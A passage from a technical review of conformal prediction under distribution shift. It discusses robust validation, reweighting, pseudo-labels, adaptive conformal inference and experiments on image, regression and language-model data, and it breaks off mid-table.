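The separate treatment gives intervals about 21% narrower than those from the joint ball, which does not use the fact that most of the shift is a known change of mix.

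With many input variables, the difference can be much greater. In Ai and Ren's simulation with the largest covariate shift, the inputs alone have a divergence of 0.64. Adding 0.01 for the conditional shift gives a joint radius of 0.65, and 90% coverage at that radius requires the 99.994% quantile. A finite threshold at that level requires about 17,000 calibration scores. Ai and Ren had 1,000, which explains why the joint method often returned infinite intervals in their simulations.

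### What the separate treatment requires

The guarantee is exact only if the analyst knows the weights. Ai and Ren show that when the weights are estimated, guaranteed coverage falls by half their average absolute error (with weights scaled to have a mean of 1), multiplied by the slope of g at the chosen level. In the example that slope is about 1.25, so an average error of 0.1 reduces guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 84%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but the guarantee is weaker than that of the joint method, which doesn't estimate weights.

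A second version of the method is meant to reduce this problem. It also predicts, from the input, the probability that the score lies below a given threshold. The loss of coverage depends on the product of the errors in the weight model and this second model, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. The loss stays small if either model is accurate, provided that the estimated weights are bounded.

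The old and new inputs must also overlap. Reweighting colour photographs cannot produce black-and-white ones, so the method does not help in that example, even though the scores may have barely changed. An input that was very rare in the calibration data can also get an uninformative prediction set. With 1,000 calibration scores whose weights average 1 and a quantile level of 93.7%, the threshold is infinite for any input with a weight above about 67.

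The method suits problems where the analyst knows the relevant inputs for the whole target population. Ai and Ren apply it to treatment effects. Suppose a hospital has records for all its patients but knows a drug's outcome only for those who took it. To predict the outcome for every patient, the hospital can weight each treated patient by the inverse of the estimated probability that a patient with the same record would be treated. This corrects for recorded differences between treated and untreated patients, such as age.

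Doctors may also have chosen patients for reasons missing from the records, such as how frail they looked. This creates a conditional shift, because treated and untreated patients with the same record may respond differently. If the divergence between the two groups' outcome distributions is at most ρ, and a fraction e of patients with that record took the drug, then the divergence between the outcome distributions of all patients with that record and of the treated ones is at most (1−e)ρ. The factor 1−e appears because the target population includes the treated patients.

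The hospital can construct a similar interval for the outcome without the drug and combine the two into an interval for the drug's effect on a patient. For 90% coverage of the effect, it can use 95% intervals for the two outcomes, since the chance that at least one misses is then at most 10%. The hospital cannot determine from its records how large ρ should be, because it never observes the same patient both with and without the drug.

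## Deciding how large a shift to assume

To compute a certificate, the analyst must choose the radius ρ before seeing any data from the new distribution. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that Cauchois and colleagues have no data to estimate the size of the shift from. Cauchois and colleagues agree that the "right" level of robustness is an open question, perhaps the most glaring one they leave.

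### The objection from the unknown radius

The objection runs as follows.

1. The certificate promises coverage of 1−α only if ρ*, the size of the shift that in fact occurs, is at most ρ.
2. The size of ρ* depends on the future distribution Q as well as on the present distribution P.
3. The calibration data come only from P. If house prices stay stable in one possible future and collapse in another, today's calibration data look the same in both.
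4. Any rule that computes ρ from the calibration data therefore gives the same answer for both futures, and for some Q that answer is too small.

More calibration data would not help us choose the radius, because we could know P exactly and still not know Q. Choosing a huge radius does not solve the problem either, because the prediction sets then grow until they contain nearly every label.

Cauchois and colleagues do not dispute this logic, but they offer an inductive argument that they call well motivated "but still heuristic". They argue that if a model's errors already vary a lot between parts of the present data, they are likely to vary in the future too, and that there is no reason to expect future data to shift less than the present data vary internally. Suppose a shop sells in three countries and its prediction sets reach 90% coverage in each. Coverage in any future mix of the three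 is a weighted average of those rates, so it is also at least 90%. This bound may not hold for a fourth country, or if customers in the first three change their habits.

### Worst coverage over large regions

To apply the idea without a list of countries, Cauchois and colleagues search the input space for regions where coverage is poor. They define the worst coverage of a prediction set C as

the minimum of P( Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R ) over all regions R in a chosen family with P(X ∈ R) ≥ δ

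The analyst chooses a family of regions and the smallest share δ of the data that a region may contain. One such family is slabs. A slab contains the inputs x for which a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b, where v is a direction in the input space. If v points along the floor-area axis, a slab contains all houses with floor areas between two values. The analyst then aims to raise the threshold until coverage in the worst region is at least 1−α.

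Considering only simple regions can keep the threshold lower. If every subset containing one third of the cases counted, including subsets chosen by their errors, a single subset could contain every miss. Keeping misses to at most 10% of that subset would limit them to 3.3% of all cases, which requires setting the threshold at the 96.7% quantile of the scores. Slabs can isolate large errors only where those errors are related to the inputs.

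Searching all directions for the worst slab is intractable when there are many inputs, but searching along one direction is fast. The two algorithms of Cauchois and colleagues differ in how they choose the directions to search.

Their main example is a regression whose noise grows in one direction:

Y = μ(X) + h(vᵀX) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise and h never decreases. Suppose a model predicts house prices correctly on average, with a standard error of $10,000 for the two thirds of houses nearest the city and $20,000 for the most remote third. Suppose also that all inputs are independent and normally distributed, and that there is enough data to ignore sampling error. The ordinary 90% interval has a half-width of $22,800 and covers 97.7% of the nearer houses but only 75% of the remote ones.

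### Algorithm 1: sampling directions

1. Draw k directions at random, for example uniformly.
2. For each candidate threshold and each direction, find the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the calibration examples.
3. Take the smallest threshold for which this lowest coverage reaches 1−α in at least a share 1−α_v of the directions.
4. Report the largest radius ρ̂ whose worst-case quantile does not exceed that threshold.

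The last step does not change the prediction sets when all scores differ. It shows that the sets also keep their coverage under any shift in the scores of size ρ̂ or less, including shifts unrelated to slabs.

Theorem 2 of Cauchois and colleagues says that the threshold does nearly what step 3 asks of it, on the population as well as on the sample. With 95% confidence, coverage in regions slightly larger than δ falls short of 1−α by at most

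c · √( (V ln n + 3) / (δn) )

for all but a share α_v of the directions, plus an error that shrinks as k grows. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family of regions is, which for slabs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The theorem also limits excess caution. If the scores are continuous, the worst coverage is at most slightly above 1−α in a share of directions close to α_v.

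The theorem doesn't specify the constant c, so it gives a rate of improvement but no usable number. With V = 10, n = 5,000 and δ = 1/3, the square root is 0.23, which would be a shortfall of 23 percentage points if c were 1. More importantly for the objection, every probability in the theorem refers to regions of P, and nothing in the theorem limits ρ*.

The allowance α_v can also cause Algorithm 1 to miss the direction that matters. Cauchois and colleagues used α_v = 5% and δ = 1/3 in a simulation. With these settings and two inputs, the algorithm gives the house-price intervals a half-width of about $32,600, nearly enough for 90% coverage of remote houses. With 100 inputs, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to remoteness, so the half-width drops to about $24,400 and coverage of remote houses is 78%, barely better than without the algorithm. An analyst who suspects a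 particular direction, such as time, can avoid this by sampling it more often.

### Algorithm 2: finding the worst direction by regression

Algorithm 2 looks for the one direction in which the scores rise fastest.

1. Split the calibration set in two.
2. On one half, regress the score on the inputs by least squares. The coefficients form the direction v̂.
3. On the other half, find the smallest threshold for which every region along v̂ with a share of at least δ has coverage of at least 1−α.
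4. Convert the threshold to a radius ρ̂ as before.

In the house-price example, given enough data, the regression identifies remoteness no matter how many inputs there are. The half-width becomes $32,900, which covers exactly 90% of remote houses and 96.6% of all houses. For a 90% target, this half-width corresponds to ρ̂ = 0.066.

The algorithm chooses a threshold for certain shifts and then expresses it as the radius ρ̂, which is not an estimate of ρ*. If all future sales were of remote houses, the divergence between the old and new score distributions would be at least 0.13, twice ρ̂, but coverage would still be 90%. The condition ρ* ≤ ρ is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, because most shifts of a given size are less harmful than the worst one.

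Theorem 3 says that, as the data grow, worst coverage over all half-spaces with a share of at least δ approaches a value no lower than 1−α. (A half-space contains every input beyond some point in one direction.) It approaches exactly 1−α if the scores are also distinct. The theorem needs much stronger assumptions than Theorem 2:

- Scores rise steadily along a single direction v*, and no other half-space of at least the same share has higher scores.
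- The estimated direction converges to v*, and the score function settles down too.
- The scores and the inputs along every direction have continuous distributions.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that the noise example satisfies the condition on v* when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. They also show that least squares finds v* if, among other conditions, the input distribution is symmetric in all directions after rescaling. They concede that such assumptions fit poorly with conformal prediction's aim of avoiding assumptions about the distribution.

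The condition on v* is easy to break. Suppose the model prices middle-aged houses well but makes large errors on the newest and oldest. If the ages are spread symmetrically, the regression of score on age has a slope of zero, so Algorithm 2 ignores age even though it is the only input that matters.

### A shift that both algorithms miss

In the example where noise grows with remoteness, suppose interest rates rise and every house sells for $30,000 less than before, while the mix of houses and the noise stay the same. Algorithm 2's interval of ±$32,900 now covers 59% of prices, and the ordinary interval covers 28%. Algorithm 1 has a smaller half-width than Algorithm 2, so it does no better.

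A more thorough search would not have revealed the fall in advance with either algorithm, because both compare only regions of the input space, and before the fall the model's average error was zero in every region. The radius ρ̂ protects against some changes in the relation between inputs and prices, but for this change the divergence between the score distributions is at least 2.1, more than thirty times ρ̂.

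The algorithms therefore replace an assumption about ρ with an assumption that future data will resemble some large, simply shaped part of the present data. A hospital or a shop can discuss that assumption more easily than a chi-square radius. But it is still an assumption about Q, so the objection still applies to any claim that calibration data alone guarantee future coverage.

### Unlabelled inputs: reweighting

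New inputs often arrive before their labels, and the analyst can use them to measure part of the shift instead of guessing it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved the guarantee for the weighting method described earlier. The guarantee requires no radius, but it assumes that the shift is purely a covariate shift, that every new input was possible under P, and that the weights are correct up to a constant factor.

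They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression, calibrated it for 90% coverage and resampled the test data to favour certain input values. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers.

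Coverage varied more between trials after weighting, because a few heavily weighted examples do much of the work. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If only remote houses will sell, their weights are 3 and all others are 0, so the 900 calibration houses have an effective sample size, n̂, of 300. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method with n̂ examples on unshifted data, coverage varied about as much as it had for the weighted method on shifted data, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

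The test was favourable because it had only five inputs and the researchers generated the shift from a formula that one of the classifiers, logistic regression, could match exactly. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to cap its probabilities. Its intervals were also sometimes much longer. Good weights are harder to estimate when there are many inputs, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also stresses. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way round this when a simple cause drives the shift. For example, if only the ancestry of patients changes, and genetic measurements depend on ancestry as before, the weights only need to depend on ancestry.

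Reweighting does not correct for a $30,000 fall in prices. The inputs have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the method returns the ordinary interval, which has 28% coverage.

### Unlabelled inputs: pseudo-labels

The analyst can also calibrate on pseudo-labels, which the classifier itself assigns to the new inputs. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) analyse this method for shifts that change the appearance of each class, as a new camera might. They assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the inputs within each class move by a limited distance.

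Pseudo-labels have a drawback, because a classifier's own prediction always gets the best score. Siahkali and colleagues score a label by how far its output falls below the largest output for any other label, so only the predicted label can have a negative score. Pseudo-labels therefore produce a threshold no higher than zero. Each prediction set then contains the predicted label or nothing, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

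Their first theorem guarantees coverage of at least

1 − α − (average loss on the old data) − L · (average distance moved)

L limits how fast the classifier's margin, the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, can change as the input changes. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls to 0 as the margin rises to 1. If the loss is 0.10 and the last term is 0.05, subtracting both from an 80% target leaves a guarantee of 65%.

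They improve the method by replacing the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier is uncertain. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raises the threshold. The analyst uses old labelled data to choose how uncertain the classifier must be before a label is replaced. They prove that this never lowers coverage compared with plain pseudo-labels, but not that coverage reaches the target. The table shows some of their results for an 80% target, with noise of increasing strength added to images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

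| Dataset and noise level | Coverage, old labels | Coverage, pseudo-labels | Coverage, tuned pseudo-labels | Average set size, tuned pseudo-labels | Average set size, true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 3.84 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 15.23 | 5.76 |

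The tuned method is usually a large improvement, but its sets can be too large or too small. They were nearly three times larger than necessary on CIFAR-100, and they missed almost half the labels under the strongest noise on MNIST. Without new labels, a user cannot tell which error is occurring. Plain pseudo-labels can do worse than ignoring the shift, as they did on both CIFAR datasets.

### A small labelled sample

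An analyst who can label a random sample from the new population does not need a radius. The sample is exchangeable with later cases from that population, so ordinary split conformal prediction on it guarantees marginal coverage whatever the shift was. Nine labelled cases are enough for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, but stable coverage requires far more. The next table compares the options for the house-price model in two possible futures, assuming plentiful data.

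| Method | Half-width and coverage if only remote houses sell | Half-width and coverage if all prices fall by $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | $22,800, 75% | $22,800, 28% |
| Algorithm 2 | $32,900, 90% | $32,900, 59% |
| Reweighting | $32,900, 90% | $22,800, 28% |
| Recalibration on new labels | $32,900, 90% | $46,600, 90% |

Recalibration maintains the coverage guarantee after the price fall, but it makes the intervals very wide. New labels would also show that the predictions are $30,000 too high, and correcting them would bring the half-width back to $22,800.

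Marginal coverage can still hide failures on the part of the population that has changed, as with the model that memorises returning customers. Audited Conformal Prediction, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses some of the new labels to address this:

1. Split the new labelled sample in two.
2. On one part, record whether the old model's top prediction was right for each case, and train an audit model to predict this from the inputs and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
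3. Use the audit model to correct the old model's probabilities.
4. Calibrate the corrected probabilities on the other part with split conformal prediction.

For example, suppose the old model gives an image a 98% probability of showing a tumour, but the audit model gives that prediction only a 60% chance of being right. With two classes, the corrected probabilities are 60% for "tumour" and 40% for "no tumour", so the prediction set is more likely to include both classes. Learning where a model fails is easier than retraining it, so a small sample may be enough.

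The marginal guarantee comes from step 4 and holds even if the audit model is useless. A second version of the method sorts cases into groups by predicted reliability and guarantees coverage within each group. Its guarantee for groups defined by true reliability is weaker, and coverage there can fall below 1−α by up to

(1+α) × (share of cases the audit model puts in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the group)

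If the target is 90%, a group makes up 10% of cases, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the possible loss is 22 percentage points. The assurance is therefore weakest for the rarest and least reliable group.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tumour images, 90% of them from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 new labels. All methods reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that on images where the old model was unreliable. Auditing raised coverage on those images while keeping the prediction sets small, whereas retraining produced sets that were too large.

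The method needs the labelled sample to represent the cases that follow. If a bank has labels only for the transactions it chose to investigate, or if fraudsters change tactics again after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues add that a good audit model is hard to train on very few labels, especially since calibration uses some of them, and they leave continuously changing data to future work.

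### Labels that arrive after each prediction

Gibbs and Candès handle continuous change by adjusting the threshold after every case. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed miss rate α in the quantile level with a working value α_t, and updates it once the true label is known:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower α_t means a higher quantile and larger sets. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t settles only where the sets miss one case in ten.

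The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data at all. If α_t falls below zero, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. A similar argument stops it from climbing far above 1. Since α_t stays within these limits, the hits and misses must nearly balance, and after T cases

| average miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

For α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, so it takes about 18,100 cases to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

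This guarantee applies to average coverage over time, so it allows long runs of misses if other periods make up for them. After the $30,000 fall in prices, a method that starts from the ordinary interval and keeps its old calibration scores takes roughly 50 sales to bring coverage back to about 80%, so buyers in those first weeks get little protection.

The method can track real changes well. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks, and it did well on all of them. A fixed α failed clearly on the four they present in detail, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted votes in the 2020 US presidential election, taking about 3,000 counties in order of time zone to imitate the order of reporting. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply at time-zone changes, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

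The analyst must still choose a step size γ, and the best value depends on how fast the distribution changes, which is unknown. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the prediction sets swing between too large and too small. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) objects that much of the original theory, apart from the long-run guarantee, compares new scores with a fixed reference distribution, even though the analyst should use recent scores when the distribution shifts. The method also needs each label before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave open the case of labels that arrive late or in large batches, so the method does not directly suit a lender who learns about defaults years later.

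### Learning the radius from past problems

An analyst who has seen many earlier shifts could try to predict the size of the next one. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) studies this for DRO decisions, such as dividing money among investments, not for prediction sets. One model estimates the distribution of outcomes, which becomes the centre of the ambiguity set. Another predicts the distance between that centre and the true distribution, and this predicted distance becomes the radius.

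Split conformal prediction can then correct the predicted radius, treating each problem as a single example. The analyst subtracts the predicted distance from the actual distance for each past problem, then adds a high quantile of these differences to the prediction for the new problem. If past and new problems are exchangeable, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution at the chosen rate.

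Guo acknowledges that an analyst with data from a single environment cannot know the actual distance. The analyst needs simulated problems with known distributions, repeated environments, or a reliable substitute for the distance. A hospital network might use its earlier expansions to set a radius for robust validation, but by the same counting rule it would need at least nine of them for a 90% chance that the radius covers the next expansion.

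Guo tested learned radii on 1,000 simulated problems in each of four conditions. The table gives the share of problems in which the ambiguity set contained the true distribution, against a target of 95%. The neural network estimates the distribution of outcomes from the inputs, while the simple centre is the observed sample.

| Condition | Simple centre | Neural network | Neural network with a safety margin |
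|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs within the range seen in training | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Unusually low inputs | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Unusually high inputs | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Network's assumptions deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |

These rates use an approximation to Wasserstein distance that was off by about 25% on average in a small check, so their exact values deserve little weight. Still, the drop from 94.7% to 19.4% is too large to dismiss because of that error. The learned radius was reliable when new problems resembled old ones. Adding a safety margin restored its reliability for unusual inputs, but not when the model was wrong.

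Adjusting the radius in response to recent errors helped more than a better initial guess. In a separate simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt shift, a radius that adjusted this way contained the truth 94.9% of the time and took 123 observations to recover after the shift. A fixed radius contained the truth 59.3% of the time and never recovered. In tests on real financial returns, Guo had only 12 past periods for calibration, but a 95% target requires at least 19, so the corrected radius was infinite.

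## Coverage and set size in experiments

For a fixed model and score, raising the threshold only adds labels to the prediction sets, so on any test data coverage and set size rise together along a single curve. Ordinary and robust conformal prediction usually pick one threshold for all inputs, which makes them points on the same curve. Two such methods with the same coverage return practically the same sets, so experiments cannot show that one way of choosing the threshold gives smaller sets at equal coverage. Experiments can show how much coverage falls under a shift and whether a threshold chosen in advance gives coverage near the target.

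### Regression data with tilted inputs

Cauchois and colleagues began with nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine-learning data. They split each dataset at random into equal training, calibration and test sets. They then fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and calibrated intervals for 95% coverage, using the absolute error as the score. To create a shift, they found the direction v in which the test inputs vary most and gave each test example with input x a weight proportional to exp(a·vᵀx). The sign of a determines which end of that direction gets more weight. They tried values of a from −0.64 to 0.64 and repeated the experiment on 50 random splits.

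Ordinary intervals often covered less than 95%, even for small values of a. For the robust intervals, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median chi-square divergence between the original and reweighted data across all datasets and values of a. With a 95% target, this radius means using about the 97% quantile of the scores. The experiment therefore tests whether calibrating for 97% coverage gives 95% coverage after these shifts.

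They plot the robust coverage without listing the values, but state that it averaged above 95% on five datasets where ordinary intervals had failed. They report divergences between 0.02 and 0.05 for four of these datasets. The fifth, which records the noise of aircraft wing sections, has a divergence of 3.65, or 365 times the assumed radius. They do not report the same success for banking, Boston housing and California housing, where they say the shifts were larger. Coverage held on the ninth dataset, ailerons, despite a larger shift.

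All five of the listed divergences exceed the radius, so the 95% guarantee did not apply to shifts of that size. For a divergence of 0.05 the guaranteed coverage is still at least 92%, but for 3.65 it is below 70%. Where the intervals still covered 95%, the tilt was far from the worst shift of its size. One reason is that the divergence was measured on the inputs, and the scores may shift much less. Another is that a tilt towards large houses, for example, produces more large errors only if the model does worse on large houses. The intervals worked well on these datasets, but this does not confirm the theorem, which allowed coverage to fall much further.

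### A model with the wrong coefficients

In a second experiment, Cauchois and colleagues varied how wrong the model is. The inputs are ten independent standard normal variables, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus standard normal noise. The model also predicts a weighted sum, with weights that range from the true ones to ones at right angles to them. After calibration on 5,000 examples, the mean of one input moves from 0 to 2, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The target coverage is 95%, and Algorithm 1 sets the radius from the calibration data.

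The measured results again appear only in plots, but the set-up is enough to calculate how ordinary intervals behave. With the right weights, the errors are pure noise, so the half-width is 1.96 and coverage stays at 95% after the shift. With completely wrong weights, the errors have a variance of 3 and the half-width is 3.39. Coverage after the shift is then between 63% and 95%, depending on how far off the model's weight on the shifted input is. In the worst case, restoring 95% coverage requires a half-width of 5.68.

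Cauchois and colleagues report that the robust intervals kept their coverage over a reasonably wide range of wrong weights and were only slightly wider than ordinary ones when the weights were right. The example also shows why they limit the shift in scores rather than in inputs. The chi-square divergence between the old and new inputs is about 27 for every model. A certificate with that radius would use the 99.995% quantile even for the correct model, whose scores do not change.

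They add that robust intervals have higher coverage than ordinary ones of the same size. This is impossible for a single model, since two intervals with the same centre and width are the same interval. The comparison must therefore mix models with different weights, so that an ordinary interval comes from a worse model than a robust interval of the same width.

### Rebuilt image test sets

The most realistic test in *Robust Validation* uses shifts that nobody designed. Cauchois and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 70% of the original images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and calibrated on the other 30% using negative log-probability as the score. They then tested on 50,000 newer handwritten digits and on rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (the latter called ImageNetV2). They repeated the experiment for 20 random splits.

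Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and 80% of ImageNetV2, against a target of 90%. They therefore missed more than twice as many images as intended on CIFAR-10 and twice as many on ImageNetV2. Coverage was also below target on the new digits, where the shift was milder.

Cauchois and colleagues chose the radius for the robust sets in three ways, using only the calibration data: Algorithm 1, Algorithm 2, and a variant of Algorithm 2 that searches for the direction separating the higher half of the scores from the lower half. All three gave similar coverage, which was higher than the ordinary method's. They describe the robust sets as "not substantially larger" than the ordinary ones. The robust coverage and set sizes again appear only in plots.

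In its ImageNet test, the paper describes ImageNetV2 as having 200 classes, but the dataset contains ten photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The difference matters when judging set size, since ten labels would be 5% of 200 classes but only 1% of 1,000.

The drop in coverage is also surprisingly large for the version of ImageNetV2 that Cauchois and colleagues name, the easier one with the 70% limit on selection frequency. Recht and colleagues found that models lost only about three points of accuracy on that version, so a ten-point loss of coverage may have had causes besides the new photographs.

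### Noisy images, wrong labels and wildlife cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their Lévy–Prokhorov threshold on shifts designed to match it. They added random noise of at most u to every pixel value in the MNIST and ImageNet test images, and replaced a fraction of the test labels with a neighbouring label. The networks were fixed, the calibration images were clean, and the target coverage was 90%. They set ρ to the fraction of replaced labels and ε to 2u. When the score is a label's negative log-probability, adding ε to the threshold divides the minimum probability for including a label in the prediction set by e^ε.

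| Noise limit u | Wrong labels | Quantile level | Added to threshold | Lowest admitted probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 91% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 92.5% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 95% | 2 | 7.4 |

Across 30 random splits, ordinary sets lost more coverage as the noise and the share of wrong labels grew. The Lévy–Prokhorov sets and the sets from a chi-square ball both kept at least 90% coverage at every combination of noise and wrong labels. The chi-square sets were similar in size to the Lévy–Prokhorov sets on ImageNet but much larger on MNIST. Aolaritei and colleagues show these results in plots, without exact figures.

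The MNIST result is weaker evidence for Lévy–Prokhorov sets than it appears. Both methods used the same network and score, so the chi-square sets were larger only because their threshold was higher than necessary. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius separately for each combination of noise and wrong labels, but coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they could not reliably find the smallest one that worked. They also chose the factor of 2 in ε = 2u because it gave enough coverage, but kept it fixed throughout.

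Their third dataset, iWildCam, has a naturally occurring shift. It contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, in 182 classes. A ResNet-50 network was trained on photographs from one group of cameras. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on photographs that the same cameras took on other dates, then tested on photographs from cameras in new places, where the light, background and mix of animals differ. Ordinary prediction sets included the correct class less than 90% of the time.

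The experiments measured coverage on the test data for pairs of ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Pairs that gave exactly 90% coverage produced sets of about 7 labels, which still rule out 96% of the classes. All such pairs produce nearly the same threshold, so this set size reflects the network and the new cameras more than the ambiguity set. But an analyst without labels from the new cameras would not have known which pairs to choose, and larger values of either parameter made the sets bigger than necessary.

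### Corrupted photographs

Long and colleagues give exact set sizes, starting with unshifted ImageNet photographs. They used a fixed ResNet-152 network with 1 − p(y|x) as the score, and split the photographs randomly into 1,000 for calibration and 49,000 for testing. They aimed for at least 90% coverage from at least 90% of calibration sets. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Set size |
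|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 90.1% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| Exact binomial correction | 91.2% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| Bernstein correction | 92.7% | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| Hoeffding correction | 93.4% | 100% | 2.7 |
| DRO, adding 0.02 to the threshold | 91.9% | 90.6% | 2.3 |
| DRO, adding 0.03 to the threshold | 93.5% | 96.5% | 3.0, or 63.1 with trivial sets |

The last row has two sizes because the added 0.03 pushed the threshold above 1, the highest possible score, in 6% of the splits, which made every set in those splits trivial.

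The shifted data came from ImageNet-C, which applies standard corruptions to the ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The calibration set was 1,000 clean photographs, and the test set consisted of versions of the rest corrupted by Gaussian noise, motion blur or fog. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe.

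Long and colleagues then set ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.002 so that the marginal method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level. Its success there therefore follows from the choice of parameters. With mild motion blur, it covered 90.7% of photographs with a median set size of 2.5, but only 74.5% of calibration sets reached the 90% target. The calibration-conditional version reached 90% for every calibration set under the same blur, with a median set size of 6.8.

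Most of that increase comes from guarding against an unlucky calibration set rather than the shift. For 1,000 scores, the marginal method uses about the 92.2% quantile. The calibration-conditional method uses about the 95.4% quantile because the Hoeffding correction adds 3.4 percentage points to the 2 points for ρ. The exact binomial method would need only about the 93% quantile for the same guarantee, so its sets should be much closer in size to the marginal ones.

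At the second severity level, the calibration-conditional version still reached 90% coverage for nearly all calibration sets under all three corruptions. This is better evidence than the result at the mildest level, which influenced the choice of parameters. At higher levels, the method reached 90% coverage for fewer calibration sets.

The DRO version for shifted data maintained coverage best under severe corruption, but largely by returning sets that contained every label, so coverage alone would overstate its robustness. At the highest severity, it still reached the target coverage for roughly 40% of calibration sets. Even with mild motion blur, it returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of trials, and its median set size was 10.7.

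How much such a failure matters depends on the task. Long and colleagues extend their study to multiple-choice questions and vehicle trajectories. With four options per question, a trivial set is easy to produce but contains only four answers. For trajectories, the set is a ball around the predicted position, and its radius has no upper limit. If the ball is very large, a planner that must avoid it may have no path left. For a simulated vehicle moving among obstacles, Rahaman and colleagues reduced this problem by generating synthetic calibration data for the current conditions, but reported that the robust correction was still necessary.

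### Language models on harder subjects

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how thresholds for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They calibrated the thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on algebra problems, MATH-500 (a broader set of competition mathematics), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

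To score an answer, the method samples several responses to a question and counts how often each answer appears. The correct answer's score is the share of responses that gave a more frequent answer, plus a random fraction of the share that gave the correct answer. If the correct answer never appears, its score is 1. A prediction set therefore lists the most frequent answers, and a threshold of 1 admits every possible answer, including those the model never gave.

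With a target of 88%, coverage was 87.9% on new GSM8K problems, 83.6% on algebra, 76.8% on MATH-500 and 70.4% on GPQA-Diamond. The test sets had 200 to 400 questions, so the standard errors are about two to three percentage points. The drop on algebra could partly be chance, but the drops on the other two subjects could not. Fayyazi and colleagues made no correction for the shift, and their table of these results does not include set sizes. (Elsewhere they list a target of 84% for GSM8K at the same stage of training, so the exact target is uncertain.)

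The model was fixed during this test, but the calibration questions had some influence on its training. *C-GRPO* is a training method that uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses the model generates for each practice question. Fayyazi and colleagues recomputed these thresholds every 50 steps on the same 200 calibration questions. The 87.9% coverage on new GSM8K problems suggests that this did little harm, but the experiment does not quite match robust validation, in which calibration data play no part in training.

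They compare the results with a theoretical lower limit, which is the target minus the total variation distance between the two sets of questions and a small correction for sample size. For GPQA-Diamond, they estimate a distance of 0.29, so the limit is 58.5%, below the measured 70.4%. But they estimate the distance from a few summaries, such as how often the model solves the questions and how many words the questions share. By the data processing inequality, such summaries can understate the true distance but not overstate it. A reader could tell almost any graduate science question from a school mathematics problem, so the true distance is close to 1, which makes the limit uninformative because it falls to about zero or below.

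### How large these shifts were

The drop in coverage under an ordinary threshold also gives a lower bound on the size of the shift. If coverage falls from β to z, the chi-square divergence between the old and new score distributions is at least (β−z)²/(2β(1−β)), by the formula for hits and misses. The table applies this bound to the results above, treating coverage before the shift as equal to the target. The last column gives the quantile level that a certificate would use if its radius were equal to the bound.

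| Test data | Target | Ordinary coverage | Smallest possible divergence | Quantile level |
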